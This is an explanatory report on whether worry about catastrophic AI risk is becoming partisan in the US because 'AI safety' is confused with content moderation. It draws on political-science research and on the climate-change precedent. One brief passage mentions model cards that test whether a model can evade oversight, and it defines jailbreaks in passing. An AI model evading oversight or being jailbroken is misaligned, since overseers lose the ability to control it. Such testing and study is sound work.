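# Is AI risk becoming a partisan issue because it is associated with content moderation?

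## What is the claim, and what would count as AI risk becoming partisan?

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the chance that AI systems cause harm on the scale of mass death, loss of human control over AI, or human extinction. A common example is a chatbot that guides a person with little training through making a pandemic virus. Content moderation is the rules and practices that an online platform or an AI company uses to remove, limit, label or refuse certain speech. A social network moderates content when it deletes a post for containing a racial slur, and so does a chatbot when it declines to write the slur.

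Americans have divided by party over content moderation for years. Catastrophic risk from AI is a newer subject, and for some time neither major party had a clear position on it. Some people who work on the risk now fear that it is becoming partisan too. They suspect that voters who resent speech rules mistake warnings about AI for calls for more such rules.

Speech rules are not specific to one political side. Techdirt's *Everyone Hates Trust & Safety* (2025) points out that every platform hosting other people's words needs rules and a way to enforce them, just as city council meetings and book clubs do. People disagree about which rules to have and who should write them. Many platforms give this job to a department called "trust and safety", so the word "safety" was associated with speech rules before chatbots arrived.

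### Two meanings of "AI safety"

AI companies now use the word "safety" for both subjects, sometimes within a few pages. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), a technical summary released with the model, has one part on "content safety" and another on "frontier safety". The content safety part lists what the model should not produce, including hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material and medical advice that contradicts scientific consensus. The frontier safety part reports whether the model could seriously help someone build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon or attack computer systems, and whether the model shows early signs of being able to evade oversight. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) keeps the same two headings.

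OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) divides the topics differently, putting disallowed content, teenage users and mental health under "Safety" and severe biological, chemical and cyber harm under "Preparedness". A reader who looked up "safety" there would find mostly content rules. OpenAI also tests whether the model follows content rules at its lowest reasoning settings, because most people use it that way, but tests dangerous capabilities at maximum effort to learn their upper bound.

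Researchers use the term "AI safety" no more consistently. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) distinguishes three senses in the literature it reviews: detecting harmful content, resisting "jailbreaks" (tricks that get a model to produce what its makers trained it to refuse), and preventing fraud or privacy leaks by models that operate software tools. That list does not include preventing human extinction, but in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini collected several definitions in which preventing extinction and similar catastrophes is the field's whole purpose, or nearly so.

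Harding and Kirk-Giannini think the narrow definition is a mistake. They want "AI safety" to cover all work that aims to reduce harm from AI, including work on bias and misinformation, so that each effort competes on its merits. They also want experts on social harms to have a voice in political conversations about safety. They say a good definition should help to reduce harm, among other tests. Their broad definition could fail that test if it led one party to stop supporting work on catastrophic risk. Yitz (2022), in *Public-facing Censorship Is Safety Theater, Causing Reputational Damage*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, had already warned of a similar problem, that people who work on existential dangers lose credibility when companies present censorship as safety.

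AI risk and content moderation are hard to separate because some measures belong to both. A chatbot that refuses to explain how to grow a dangerous virus is restricting speech to prevent a catastrophe. The British government tried to separate the two in February 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It promised in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" and would study the most serious risks. But the same press release gave the institute a role in fighting AI-made images of child sexual abuse, which content moderators also remove. Some specialists objected to the institute dropping its focus on bias, including Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, as The Independent reported in *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government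 agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

The difference in scale is still large. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, includes the comment that toxic content is unlikely to cause a catastrophe within five years unless something else also goes badly wrong, such as widespread institutional collapse. It also includes a comment that such content has already led to deaths.

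### The claim as a chain

The censorship explanation has four links, and it needs all of them:

1. Americans already divide by party over restrictions on speech.
2. People come to see efforts to reduce catastrophic AI risk as restrictions on speech.
3. Dislike of that remedy passes to the people who warn of the risk.
4. Belief in the risk itself then falls on the side that dislikes the remedy.

Confusion between reducing AI risk and restricting speech is easy to find in print. *Obama's 'Doomsday' Message Is About Locking in Woke AI Permanently* (Becker, 2026), an opinion column on the conservative site RedState, treated Barack Obama's September 2026 warning about AI as a possible cover for political control of the technology. The column shows that a writer made the connection, but only data on the public can show whether readers accepted it. Some people who warn of extinction accept part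 of the blame for the confusion. In an online comment, Max Winga blamed poor messaging and the effort spent on stopping AIs from "saying bad words", which Winga thinks has almost nothing to do with making superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) safe.

People who warn about AI have also faced hostility, though not always because of the dispute over speech. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, describes social media accounts that accused them of running a paid campaign for "left-wing or globalist agendas". The same wave of criticism included the charge that the warnings serve to entrench OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI companies. Someone could believe that without ever thinking about censorship. Johnston argues that industry insiders and political groups amplified the attacks, which would make them partly a lobbying effort.

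*You're an AI Expert, Not an Influencer* imagines an AI expert called Steve who posts an attack on something called "Worm", then tries to talk about AI risk with pro-Worm politicians. Steve's opponents in the AI industry can point to the post instead of answering his argument about AI, and they can use it against his colleagues too. The story doesn't involve speech rules, so distrust of people who warn about AI risk supports the censorship explanation only where that distrust grew out of the dispute about speech.

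The step from distrusting a messenger to doubting the danger needs the most evidence. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* illustrates it with an astronomer who finds an asteroid that has a 50% chance of hitting the Earth, and who posts constantly about zoning reform between television appearances. The audience begins to wonder how real the asteroid can be, and starts to treat it as a political cause. But people can also resent a remedy, distrust everyone who proposes it, and still believe in the danger. Psychologists use the term "solution aversion" for the opposite reaction, in which people doubt that a problem is real because they dislike the remedy attached to it. If that reaction is weak with AI, the parties could fight over AI regulation while their voters stay equally afraid of AI.

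A partisan gap in fear of AI could also open for reasons unrelated to censorship. Voters may follow signals from their own politicians (elite cues) or come to trust one party more on the subject (issue ownership). Finding a gap is therefore not enough to show that the association with content moderation caused it.

### What a party gap is, and how one opens

In this report, AI risk is "becoming partisan" if people's views on it have begun to line up with their party, which political scientists call sorting. This shows up as a partisan gap where there was none before. The gap is the share of Democrats who hold a view minus the share of Republicans who hold it, in percentage points.

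Polarisation is the movement of opinions towards opposite extremes, whereas sorting can happen without anyone becoming more extreme. If everyone rated the danger from AI at 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, and half the members of each party then moved to 1 and the other half to 9, the country would have polarised sharply, but the parties would still not differ. Salience, the attention and weight that people give an issue, can differ between parties even when their opinions do not. For example, equal shares of Democrats and Republicans might say they fear an AI catastrophe, while only the Democrats let that fear affect their vote. Politicians would then hear about it mainly from one side, but a poll about fear alone would show no gap.

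Even a simple gap between the parties can arise in more than one way. Suppose a pollster asks 500 Democrats and 500 Republicans whether they worry that AI will cause a catastrophe, and 200 in each party say yes. A year later the pollster asks the same 1,000 people again and finds a 20-point gap. The figures below are also invented.

| | Democrats worried | Republicans worried | Partisan gap | Whole sample worried |
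|---|---|---|---|---|
| First survey | 40% | 40% | 0 points | 40% |
| Second survey, if Democrats grow more worried | 60% | 40% | 20 points | 50% |
| Second survey, if Republicans grow less worried | 40% | 20% | 20 points | 30% |
| Second survey, if people change party | 50% | 30% | 20 points | 40% |

In the bottom row, fifty worried Republicans have become Democrats and fifty unworried Democrats have become Republicans, perhaps over taxes or immigration, but nobody has changed their mind about AI. A pollster who surveyed different people the second time could mistake this for people changing their minds about AI. Surveying the same people both times avoids this error.

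The censorship explanation predicts that worry about AI risk will fall among Republicans, since they object more to content moderation. A rise among Democrats alone would fit it badly. The result would be harder to interpret if worry rose in both parties, say from 40% to 70% among Democrats and from 40% to 50% among Republicans. Talk of censorship might have limited the rise among Republicans, or Democrats might have had their own reasons to become more worried. Two surveys could not settle this without also measuring whether the Republicans whose worry rose least were the ones who connected AI risk with speech rules.

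The measured gap between the parties can also change by chance. If a survey samples 500 people from each party and about 40% of each group give a particular answer, the gap has a sampling error of about 6 points either way. For the change in the gap between two such surveys with fresh samples, the margin is about 9 points, so an increase from 2 points to 7 may be due to chance.

### Fear, unease and support for regulation

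Polls about AI measure different things, and news reports often don't distinguish between them. Some polls measure fear of catastrophe by asking how likely AI is to end human life or escape human control. Others measure general unease, for example by asking whether people feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Still others measure support for regulation, such as a law requiring companies to test their models before release.

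The parties can differ on one of these without differing on the others. A Republican may think extinction is a real possibility but not trust a federal agency to prevent it, while a Democrat may dismiss the extinction risk as science fiction but want strict rules because of discrimination in hiring. Unease about AI can also come from lost jobs, electricity bills or children's use of chatbots, and people in both parties may share those worries even where they disagree about extinction.

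A poll's questions determine which part of the censorship explanation it can test. If Republicans see safety rules as speech rules, a partisan gap in support for regulation should appear, but it would also appear if they simply dislike regulation. Such a gap doesn't show whether they doubt the danger, and only questions about the danger itself can show that belief in it has fallen. Questions about "AI safety" are the least helpful unless the pollster explains the term, because one person may think of engineered viruses and another of a chatbot that refuses to tell a rude joke.

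### Why a party label would matter

A safeguard that only one party supports is at risk whenever that party loses power. *Preventing AI Safety Politicization*, an essay on a forum for effective altruism, a movement that funds much work on catastrophic risk, describes the worst case as one party completely opposing safety measures. The essay also gives a reason to expect a milder outcome. Gun control is highly partisan in the United States, but members of both parties widely support keeping guns from people under domestic-violence restraining orders.

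The American counterpart of the British institute has already been through a change of government. The Biden administration set up the U.S. AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, as Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick explained the decision in the language of the speech dispute, complaining of "censorship and regulations" that had gone on "under the guise of national security". The new center nonetheless kept the job of evaluating AI systems for risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a post for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, presented this as the old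 core mission under a new name, and as a sign that the mission had support in both parties.

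## How does an issue that belongs to no party come to belong to one?

Most political issues never come to belong to a party. Officials and specialists argue about them, but hardly anyone else notices, and they don't decide elections. Political scientists have two main accounts of how some issues do come to belong to a party. In "issue ownership," the public comes to believe that one party handles a problem better. In "issue evolution," voters' own views on an issue come to line up with their party. One can happen without the other. For example, nearly all Americans want less crime, even if they disagree about which party to trust to fight it.

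Democrats could therefore come to "own" AI risk while Republicans remained just as afraid of an AI catastrophe, which would not be enough to support the censorship explanation.

### Why voters trust one party more on some issues

Petrocik (1996), in *Issue Ownership in Presidential Elections, with a 1980 Case-Study*, argued that campaigns matter because they set the criteria voters use to choose between candidates. A candidate whose party has a good reputation on schools and a bad one on crime gains more by talking about schools than by arguing about crime. On this theory, rival candidates will often campaign on different issues.

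Americans consistently name Republicans as the better party on national security and crime, and Democrats on education and the environment. *Partisan Priorities* (Egan 2013) attributes these reputations to the parties' priorities rather than to good results or popular policies. A party in power passes more laws and spends more money on the issues it owns, and its leaders and voters keep naming those issues as the nation's most important. The parties also tend to be most rigid on these issues, and politicians often ignore what citizens want on them. A party that took up AI risk in this way would give it attention and money, but might write rules that suited its own activists better than the public.

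Some issues have no permanent owner. *Issue Ownership and Presidential Campaigning, 1952-2000* (Petrocik, Benoit and Hansen, 2003) puts the state of the economy, national security and the conduct of officials in this class, where events can give either party an advantage. AI catastrophe may be similar. If a serious AI disaster happened under a Republican president, Democrats could gain from it even if they had said little about AI beforehand, and Republicans could equally gain from one under a Democratic president.

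### Leaders divide first

The classic case of issue evolution is race. Carmines and Stimson (1986), in *On the Structure and Sequence of Issue Evolution*, traced how desegregation became a party issue between 1945 and 1980. At the start of that period Republicans in Congress were the more liberal party on race, largely because so many Democrats came from the South. By the end Democrats were the more liberal party in every region. Carmines and Stimson describe a sequence of four steps:

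1. Politicians in the two parties begin to take different positions.
2. Voters notice the difference.
3. Voters who hold strong views on the issue warm to one party and cool towards the other.
4. The views of the two parties' supporters move apart, partly because some people switch party and partly because new voters pick a party with the issue in mind.

Voters were slow to notice that the parties were changing on civil rights. The Senate had begun to shift in 1959, after liberal Democrats replaced some racially liberal northern Republicans. Yet in a 1960 survey on which party was more likely to see that Black Americans got fair treatment in jobs and housing, 22.7% named the Democrats, 21.3% named the Republicans and 55.9% saw no difference. The views of the parties' supporters started to separate only in 1963, when the Kennedy administration took up the civil rights movement's programme.

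To check the order of events, Carmines and Stimson tested how well each step predicted yearly changes in the gap between Democratic and Republican voters. Senate votes from four years earlier reduced the unexplained variation by 11%, and adding House votes from two years earlier brought the reduction to 34%. Voters' feelings towards the parties reduced it by 57%. Once those feelings were included, neither the votes in Congress nor voters' awareness of party differences improved the prediction, so people had to care about the difference as well as see it. The four-year lag is a rough figure, because the estimates rest on only 15 surveys and Carmines and Stimson assumed that awareness and feelings had not changed in years without one. The lag may also be different today, since the data come from a time when there were three television networks.

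If politicians divide before voters do, a poll that finds no partisan gap among voters on AI can't show that the issue will stay neutral. But a division in Congress doesn't guarantee that the public will divide later. Carmines and Stimson compare the process to natural selection because politicians send out many signals and the public ignores most of them. Their later book, *Issue Evolution* (1989), adds campaigns and party activists to the explanation.

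Race changed what the two parties were fighting about. An issue can also become part of a fight they are already having, which Layman and Carsey (2002) called "conflict extension". If the censorship explanation is right, AI risk is becoming partisan in this second way, by being tied to an older dispute over speech. A new issue might not need years of votes in Congress to become partisan this way.

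### Why the best-informed partisans diverge most

Carmines and Stimson worked with national averages. The most influential account of what happens inside one voter's head comes from the political scientist John Zaller, whose 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* set out the receive-accept-sample model. A person receives a message or misses it, then accepts or rejects it, and when a pollster calls, answers from whatever considerations happen to be on top of the pile. Zaller (1992), in the chapter *Basic processes of "attitude change"*, treats a change of mind as a shift in the balance of those considerations, not as a conversion. For a single message the core of the model is one multiplication:

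Pr(change) = Pr(reception) × Pr(acceptance, given reception)

People who pay more attention to politics receive more political messages, but they are also better at spotting the ones that conflict with their existing loyalties. The handout *Zaller's RAS Model* explains that people can resist an argument only if they know enough to see that conflict.

Suppose Democratic leaders start warning about an AI catastrophe, Republican leaders say nothing, and no voter is worried yet. All the figures below are invented.

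| Attention to politics | Receive the warning | Democrats who accept it, if received | Republicans who accept it, if received | Democrats who become worried | Republicans who become worried | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 60% | 50% | 6% | 5% | 1 point |
| Medium | 50% | 70% | 30% | 35% | 15% | 20 points |
| High | 90% | 80% | 10% | 72% | 9% | 63 points |

Inattentive voters in both parties barely change their views, because few of them hear the warning. Attentive Republicans hear it as often as attentive Democrats do, but they recognise it as coming from the other side. Among Republicans, the moderately attentive change their views most, because they follow the news closely enough to hear the warning and many of them don't know that it is associated with a party.

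The gap in this example opens because Democrats become worried. The censorship explanation requires worry to fall among Republicans, which would take an opposing message, for instance that "AI safety" is a cover for controlling speech. Zaller (1991), in *Information, Values, and Opinion*, extended the model to two opposing messages. If Republican leaders pressed their message as hard, the calculation would be the same with the parties swapped, and the Republicans who stopped worrying would mostly be those who follow politics closely. So this mechanism would not easily explain a partisan gap that appeared first among people who hardly follow politics.

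*What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (Zaller, 2012) revisits the model after twenty years. In a 2008 survey of registered voters, opinions on taxes, Iraq, abortion and handguns matched party most closely among the best informed. Within the best-informed quarter, 84% of those who wanted higher taxes on the rich also wanted few or no limits on abortion, compared with 27% of the rest. Income tax has little apparent connection to abortion, so the obvious guess is that people took both views from their party. Zaller acknowledges that a single survey can't prove this, since shared values might lead people to the same combination of views.

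Other tests have contradicted the model. Dobrzynska and Blais (2005), in *The RAS Model*, used interviews with 3,609 Canadian voters during the 1988 election, when the main issue was a free trade agreement with the United States. Reception worked much as Zaller predicted. Of the most politically aware third, 65% knew where the parties stood, compared with 30% of the least aware third. But acceptance didn't follow the model, because among people who knew the parties' positions, the more aware were no better at matching their opinion of the agreement to their loyalties. Dobrzynska and Blais suggest that when a campaign is intense enough, anyone who gets the message can connect it to their values. They also complain that the model's predictions depend on how "intense" and "familiar" a message is, which leaves a lot of room to explain results afterwards.

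In his book, Zaller described experts passing policies down to politicians and the public, but he now thinks that interest groups, activists and political intellectuals more often start new party positions. If so, AI researchers may have less influence than interest groups on the positions the parties take. Zaller also thinks he overstated how freely leaders can shape opinion, because they choose what to say partly by guessing what voters already want.

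### What happens when a party takes a side

It is hard to tell from surveys whether voters follow politicians or the reverse. Experiments can show this because the researcher decides who hears that a party has taken a position. In the best-known experiment, *Party Over Policy* (2003), the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen gave students with strong views on welfare a fake newspaper report about a new welfare plan. Half read about a plan more generous than any in the country, with almost $800 a month for a family with one child, medical insurance, housing subsidies and college tuition. The others read about a plan harsher than nearly any real one, with $250 a month and a lifetime limit of eighteen months. In each report, 95% of one party's members in the House of Representatives supported the plan and only 10% of the other's did.

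The students then rated the plan from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favour). Liberals gave it an average of 5.46 when Democrats backed it and 3.15 when Democrats opposed it. Conservatives gave it 5.49 when Republicans backed it and 2.69 when they didn't. The plan's generosity did not affect which group liked it more. In a follow-up with liberals only, those who heard nothing about the parties preferred the generous plan, by 4.75 to 3.31, but those who heard the parties' positions preferred a harsh Democratic plan to a generous Republican one, by 5.00 to 3.20. Students who knew a lot about welfare followed their party as readily as the others. In both experiments, students said on average that their party's position influenced their opinion much less than the details of the plan did.

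Cohen's last experiment is the most relevant to AI. Liberal students read about a job training programme, and some of them also read that Democrats opposed it. Of the students who read nothing about the parties, 76% wrote an editorial supporting the programme, while 71% of those who read that Democrats opposed it wrote one against it. The second group was also more likely to imagine menial work at low pay, where the others imagined useful training and decent wages, so the party's position had changed what they thought the policy was. Cohen expects this to happen most with ambiguous things, and "AI safety" is very ambiguous. This is a problem for the censorship explanation, because Republicans might come to think of AI safety as censorship after their leaders turn against it, in which case the confusion would be a result of the partisan division rather than its cause.

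Cohen's main studies used small groups of students, between 31 and 79, chosen for their strong political views. The policies they read about were invented, so the students had no other source of information on them. Later experiments used real politicians and got less uniform results.

During the 2008 presidential campaign, the political scientist Stephen Nicholson asked people about immigration reform and housing foreclosures, on which Barack Obama and John McCain had taken the same positions. Some participants heard only the policy, some heard that Obama supported it, and some heard that McCain did. Nicholson reports in *Polarizing Cues* (2014), a summary for the American Journal of Political Science, that McCain's name made Democrats more likely to oppose a policy and Obama's did the same to Republicans, but neither candidate persuaded his own party's supporters. George W. Bush's name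 also made Democrats more likely to oppose a policy, whereas naming only a party had much less effect. If AI works in the same way, a famous Democrat who warns about catastrophe could reduce Republican support for the cause even if no Republican had spoken against it.

Donald Trump's habit of taking both sides of an issue allowed a cleaner test of whether people follow a leader or a set of principles. In *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, Barber and Pope (2018) used his real statements to tell some people that he held a liberal position and others that he held a conservative one. Strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump and self-described conservatives were among the most likely to adopt the position they were told he held, whether it was liberal or conservative. So were people who knew little about politics, which seems to contradict Zaller's model but may not. In that model, attentive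 people are more likely to receive a message but also more likely to resist it, and in an experiment everyone receives the message, so only the difference in resistance remains. Barber and Pope's result also conflicts with Nicholson's on whether leaders can move their own side, though this may be because Trump is a stronger signal to Republicans than McCain was.

None of this shows that people behave the same way outside a survey. Slothuus and Bisgaard (2021), in *How Political Parties Shape Public Opinion in the Real World*, happened to be interviewing the same Danish voters repeatedly while their parties reversed position on two major welfare issues, unemployment benefits and early retirement. Supporters of those parties changed their opinions immediately and substantially, including people who had previously held the opposite view. Nemčok, Wass and Vesa, in *Partisan Influence on Policy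 Preferences in Retrenching the Welfare State*, likewise found that Finnish voters' preferences shifted when their own party introduced welfare reforms. Voters in both countries could have switched to one of several other parties if they disliked the new position, but they still tended to adopt it.

Gabriel Lenz's book *Follow the Leader?* (2012), which also relied on repeated interviews with the same people, found that voters seldom switch to the candidate who agrees with them. More often they choose a candidate first and adopt that candidate's view once they learn it. Zaller considers this perhaps the strongest evidence that presidents and candidates can lead their supporters on major issues, but he notes an odd related finding, that people give these adopted opinions little weight when they vote. A Republican who tells a pollster that AI risk is overblown because Trump thinks so may not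 penalize a candidate for wanting to regulate AI.

### Where party cues run out

Most people in a cue experiment know little about the policy except who supports it, so they understandably rely on that. In *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate*, Bullock (2011) ran two experiments that also gave people a fair amount of information about the policy. That information affected their views at least as much as the party cues did, and the cues didn't stop them from thinking about the policy. NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026) reports similar results from more recent work by Ryan McKay and a colleague at Royal Holloway, University of London, in which clear information about a policy made people less likely to let party cues dictate their opinion, while telling them to think harder had no measurable effect.

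Arguments can also persuade people whose own leader disagrees with them. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023) tested 48 persuasive messages on 24 current issues with 4,531 American partisans, some of whom also learned that their party's leader, Trump or Joe Biden, disagreed with the message. The leader's position moved people, often by more than the message did, but the message moved them about as far as it would have if they hadn't known the leader's position. The two effects seemed to add together, so a Republican who heard a good case for testing AI models, and then heard that Trump was against it, might be moved toward testing by the first and away from it by the second. Coppock (2016) similarly concluded from 20 survey experiments that people changed their minds in small steps in the direction of the information they received, whatever their ideology, and that in most cases the change lasted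 at least ten days.

Party labels therefore don't stop voters from responding to arguments, but they can still outweigh an argument through repetition. An argument that shifts opinion by a few points has little effect if Republicans hear it once and hear their leaders reject it every week. These experiments also mostly concern support for policies rather than beliefs about whether a danger exists, which two other theories address more directly.

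### Doubting a danger because of its remedy

Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay, psychologists at Duke University, coined the term "solution aversion" in 2014. In their best-known experiment, Republicans and Democrats read that scientists expected global temperatures to rise by 3.2 degrees Fahrenheit during the century. Some then read about a remedy based on government regulation, such as a tax on emissions, and others about a free-market remedy, such as new green technology. Among Republicans, 55% of those who read about the market remedy expected at least as much warming as the scientists did, compared with 22% of those who read about regulation. Democrats' answers did not depend on the remedy.

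Campbell and Kay found that solution aversion is not limited to Republicans. They also tested a remedy that liberals would dislike, loosening gun laws to reduce violent break-ins. People who favoured strict gun control thought break-ins were less common when this was the proposed answer than when the answer was to tighten gun laws.

Of everything political scientists and psychologists have tried, Campbell and Kay's experiments come closest to testing whether disliking a remedy leads people to doubt a risk. Participants' belief changed with the remedy, even though the danger and the evidence for it stayed the same. But the experiments don't directly test the claim about AI. Campbell and Kay told participants what the remedy was and measured belief minutes later, whereas someone worried about AI would have to connect the danger with speech rules unprompted, and the doubt would have to last.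 The disliked remedies were also economic regulation and looser gun laws, and speech rules might provoke a stronger or weaker reaction.

The legal scholar Dan Kahan offers a broader theory, which he calls identity-protective cognition. Holding the wrong belief about a disputed risk does an ordinary person very little direct harm, because one person's opinion won't change the climate or the murder rate. But it may badly damage their relationships with friends and neighbours if the belief marks them as a traitor to their group. People therefore have a reason to interpret evidence the way their group expects, and Kahan argues that those who are good at reasoning will be especially good at this.

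*Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (Kahan, Peters, Dawson and Slovic, 2017) tested whether politics affects how people interpret data, using a table shown to 1,111 Americans. In one version, 223 patients who used a skin cream got better and 75 got worse, while 107 who did not use it got better and 21 got worse. The raw counts make the cream look helpful, but about 75% of patients improved with it and 84% improved without it. People who were good with numbers usually saw this. Another version relabelled the same figures as cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns, with crime rising or falling. In that version, people who were good with numbers did well mainly when the right answer suited their politics, and the gap between liberals and conservatives was widest among them.

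Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) argue that experiments like this one can't separate a wish to protect one's identity from ordinary prior belief. A conservative who has long believed that gun bans fail has good reason to double-check a table showing that one worked, just as a doctor would double-check a trial in which aspirin cured cancer. The finding about numerate people has also been challenged. Persson and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment in a preregistered study and did not find more bias among people who were better with numbers. It is easier to show that people treat evidence unevenly than to show why. *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (Taber and Lodge, 2006), for example, found that people judged arguments about affirmative action to be stronger when they already agreed with them.

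Even if Kahan is right, identity-protective cognition can't explain how fear of AI would become partisan in the first place, because it works only when a belief is already identified with one side. It could explain why a partisan gap in that fear would be hard to close once it had opened for some other reason.

### What each link of the claim needs

Americans already divide by party over speech rules, which is a case of issue evolution that polls and votes can confirm. The belief that efforts against catastrophic AI risk are speech restrictions has to reach people as a message, either from leaders or through the shared word "safety". The receive-accept model of how messages change opinion implies that many voters will never have heard of this connection. Cohen's job training experiment shows that a party's position can change people's idea of what a policy involves, but participants in that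 experiment learned the party's position first.

Dislike of speech rules can spread to the people who warn about AI only if voters judge messengers by the causes they seem to support. *Policy Basis of Group Sentiments* tests a related idea, that people think better or worse of a social group depending on whether they share its policy views, across several groups and issues. Nicholson's experiments study the reverse, how dislike of a politician spreads to a policy. The last step, in which people believe less in the danger itself, requires solution aversion.

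These steps connect only if people's attitude toward one issue spreads to another because they associate the two, and researchers have tested that part least. The closest test concerns Hurricane Sandy, which hit New Jersey in October 2012. Sheagley, Chen and Farhart (2015) prompted some people to think about Obama before they rated the federal disaster agency, FEMA. In the areas the storm had struck, people high in racial resentment rated FEMA lower if they had received that prompt. Their feelings about race had spread to the agency through its association with the president. But the study measured opinions of FEMA, and people can dislike the agency and still take hurricanes seriously.

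## How did climate change become a party issue?

Climate change is the clearest case of Americans dividing by party over whether a danger is real, as well as over what to do about it. That makes it the nearest precedent for what some people fear will happen with AI. Pollsters have asked about it in the same words for decades, so their polls show which party's voters changed their views and when.

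### Which side moved, and when

Few Americans had heard of global warming before the hot summer of 1988. The next year, the polling company Gallup began asking people how much they personally worried about it and other environmental problems. *A Cooling Climate for Change?* (Guber, 2013) compares the answers from 1990, 2000 and 2010. In 1990 Democrats, Republicans and independents worried about equally. By 2000 Republicans had begun to worry less than the others, and by 2010 the parties were far apart.

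Gallup also asks when the effects of global warming will begin. The table shows the share of each party who said the effects had already begun. The figures up to 2016 come from *The Political Divide on Climate Change* (Dunlap, McCright and Yarosh, 2016), and the latest come from Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*, which reports a March 2026 survey.

| Year | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap |
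|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 52% | 48% | 4 points |
| 2001 | 61% | 49% | 12 points |
| 2004 | 57% | 42% | 15 points |
| 2008 | 76% | 42% | 34 points |
| 2010 | 70% | 29% | 41 points |
| 2016 | 75% | 41% | 34 points |
| 2026 | 82% | 28% | 54 points |

Gallup interviews only about 1,000 people each time, so the 4-point gap in 1997 could easily be chance. Most of the widening up to 2008 came from Democrats, whose figure rose by 24 points while the Republican figure fell by 6. The Republican figure then fell by 13 points in two years, recovered almost completely by 2016, and fell again.

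The partisan gap in worry about global warming has also widened. In 2001, 45% of Democrats and 23% of Republicans worried "a great deal" about it. Since 2017 the averages have been 69% and 11%, and in 2026 the Republican figure fell to a new low of 6%.

The censorship explanation predicts that belief in AI risk will fall among people who dislike the remedy. Belief in climate change did fall this way among Republicans, but only after a larger rise among Democrats. In 2008, these polls already showed a wide gap between the parties, though belief among Republicans had fallen only slightly.

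Gallup also asks whether the news exaggerates the seriousness of global warming. The share of Republicans who thought so rose from 37% in 1997 to 59% in 2008. Over the same period, the share who expected global warming to seriously threaten their own way of life rose slightly, from 20% to 26%. That share fell to 16% by 2010 and was 12% in 2026. Republicans' distrust of the news coverage therefore grew for about a decade before their concern fell. Distrust of a warning may take years to turn into doubt about the danger, if it ever does, but these polls can't show that the same people went through both stages.

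Since Gallup draws a new sample each year, some of the change could also come from people switching parties. *The Politicization of Climate Change and Polarization in the American Public's Views* (McCright and Dunlap, 2011) reports that the average Republican became slightly more conservative, about three years older and somewhat richer between 2003 and 2010, but that the gap between the parties widened even after adjusting for such differences. The analysis stops in 2010, and both parties' voters have changed a good deal since.

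Disagreement about policy came before disagreement about the danger. Guber describes research from 1998 by Stephen Klineberg and colleagues, in which liberals and conservatives were about equally worried about the environment but differed more on what the government should do. The two kinds of disagreement are now about the same size. Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) reports a Pew survey in which 87% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans supported more federal action on climate, a gap of 56 points. If the parties disagree only about regulating AI, they might therefore, but won't necessarily, come to disagree about its dangers too.

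### Why education made the gap wider

Democrats and Republicans were further apart on climate change among college graduates than among people without a degree. McCright and Dunlap pooled ten Gallup surveys from 2001 to 2010 and found that 59% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans without a degree said the effects of warming had begun, a gap of 19 points. Among graduates, the figures were 79% and 45%, a gap of 34 points. If Republicans doubted climate change because they knew too little about it, the gap should have been smaller among graduates.

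Republicans who said they understood global warming "very well" were less likely than other Republicans to think it had begun (37% compared with 44%). Democrats who said the same were more likely than other Democrats to think so (79% compared with 62%). These patterns held after McCright and Dunlap controlled for age, sex, race, income and religious attendance. But someone who thinks global warming is a hoax may also report understanding it very well, so the question partly measures confidence.

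This pattern fits Zaller's receive-accept model, in which attentive people hear more from their own side and are better at resisting the other. The pattern may not hold at the start of a dispute, however. Guber describes surveys of Americans that Jon Krosnick and colleagues conducted before and after the 1997 debate over the Kyoto climate treaty. Overall opinion hardly changed, but the parties showed signs of splitting, most clearly among people who knew little about global warming. Perhaps people who already knew something had less need to look to their party for a view. With AI, then, the least informed might divide first, and the well informed might become more divided than them later.

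### Weather, news or politicians

Public worry about global warming rose and fell a good deal in the 2000s. To find out why, Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins (2012), in *Shifting public opinion on climate change*, combined 74 surveys into a quarterly measure of concern from 2002 to 2010. They compared it with extreme weather, the supply of scientific information, media coverage, the behaviour of political leaders and the activity of campaign groups.

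Brulle and colleagues found that extreme weather had no effect on overall public concern about climate change and that scientific information had very little. The actions of political leaders and advocacy groups were critical. Media coverage also mattered, but it largely depended on what politicians did and on the state of the economy. The study covers at most 36 quarters, which is not many for separating the effects of five influences. It also measures concern in the whole public, so it can explain why concern rose and fell but not directly why the parties diverged.

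The result on weather may be overstated. Gallup notes that worry about global warming rose by at least five points in each of the three years when most Americans reported an unusually warm winter. One of those years was 2016, when the share of Republicans who said the effects of warming had begun rose from 34% to 41%. But that share was 28% in 2026, so any effect of the warm winter didn't last. If opinion on AI follows a similar pattern, a frightening incident might worry both parties for a while without preventing a later split.

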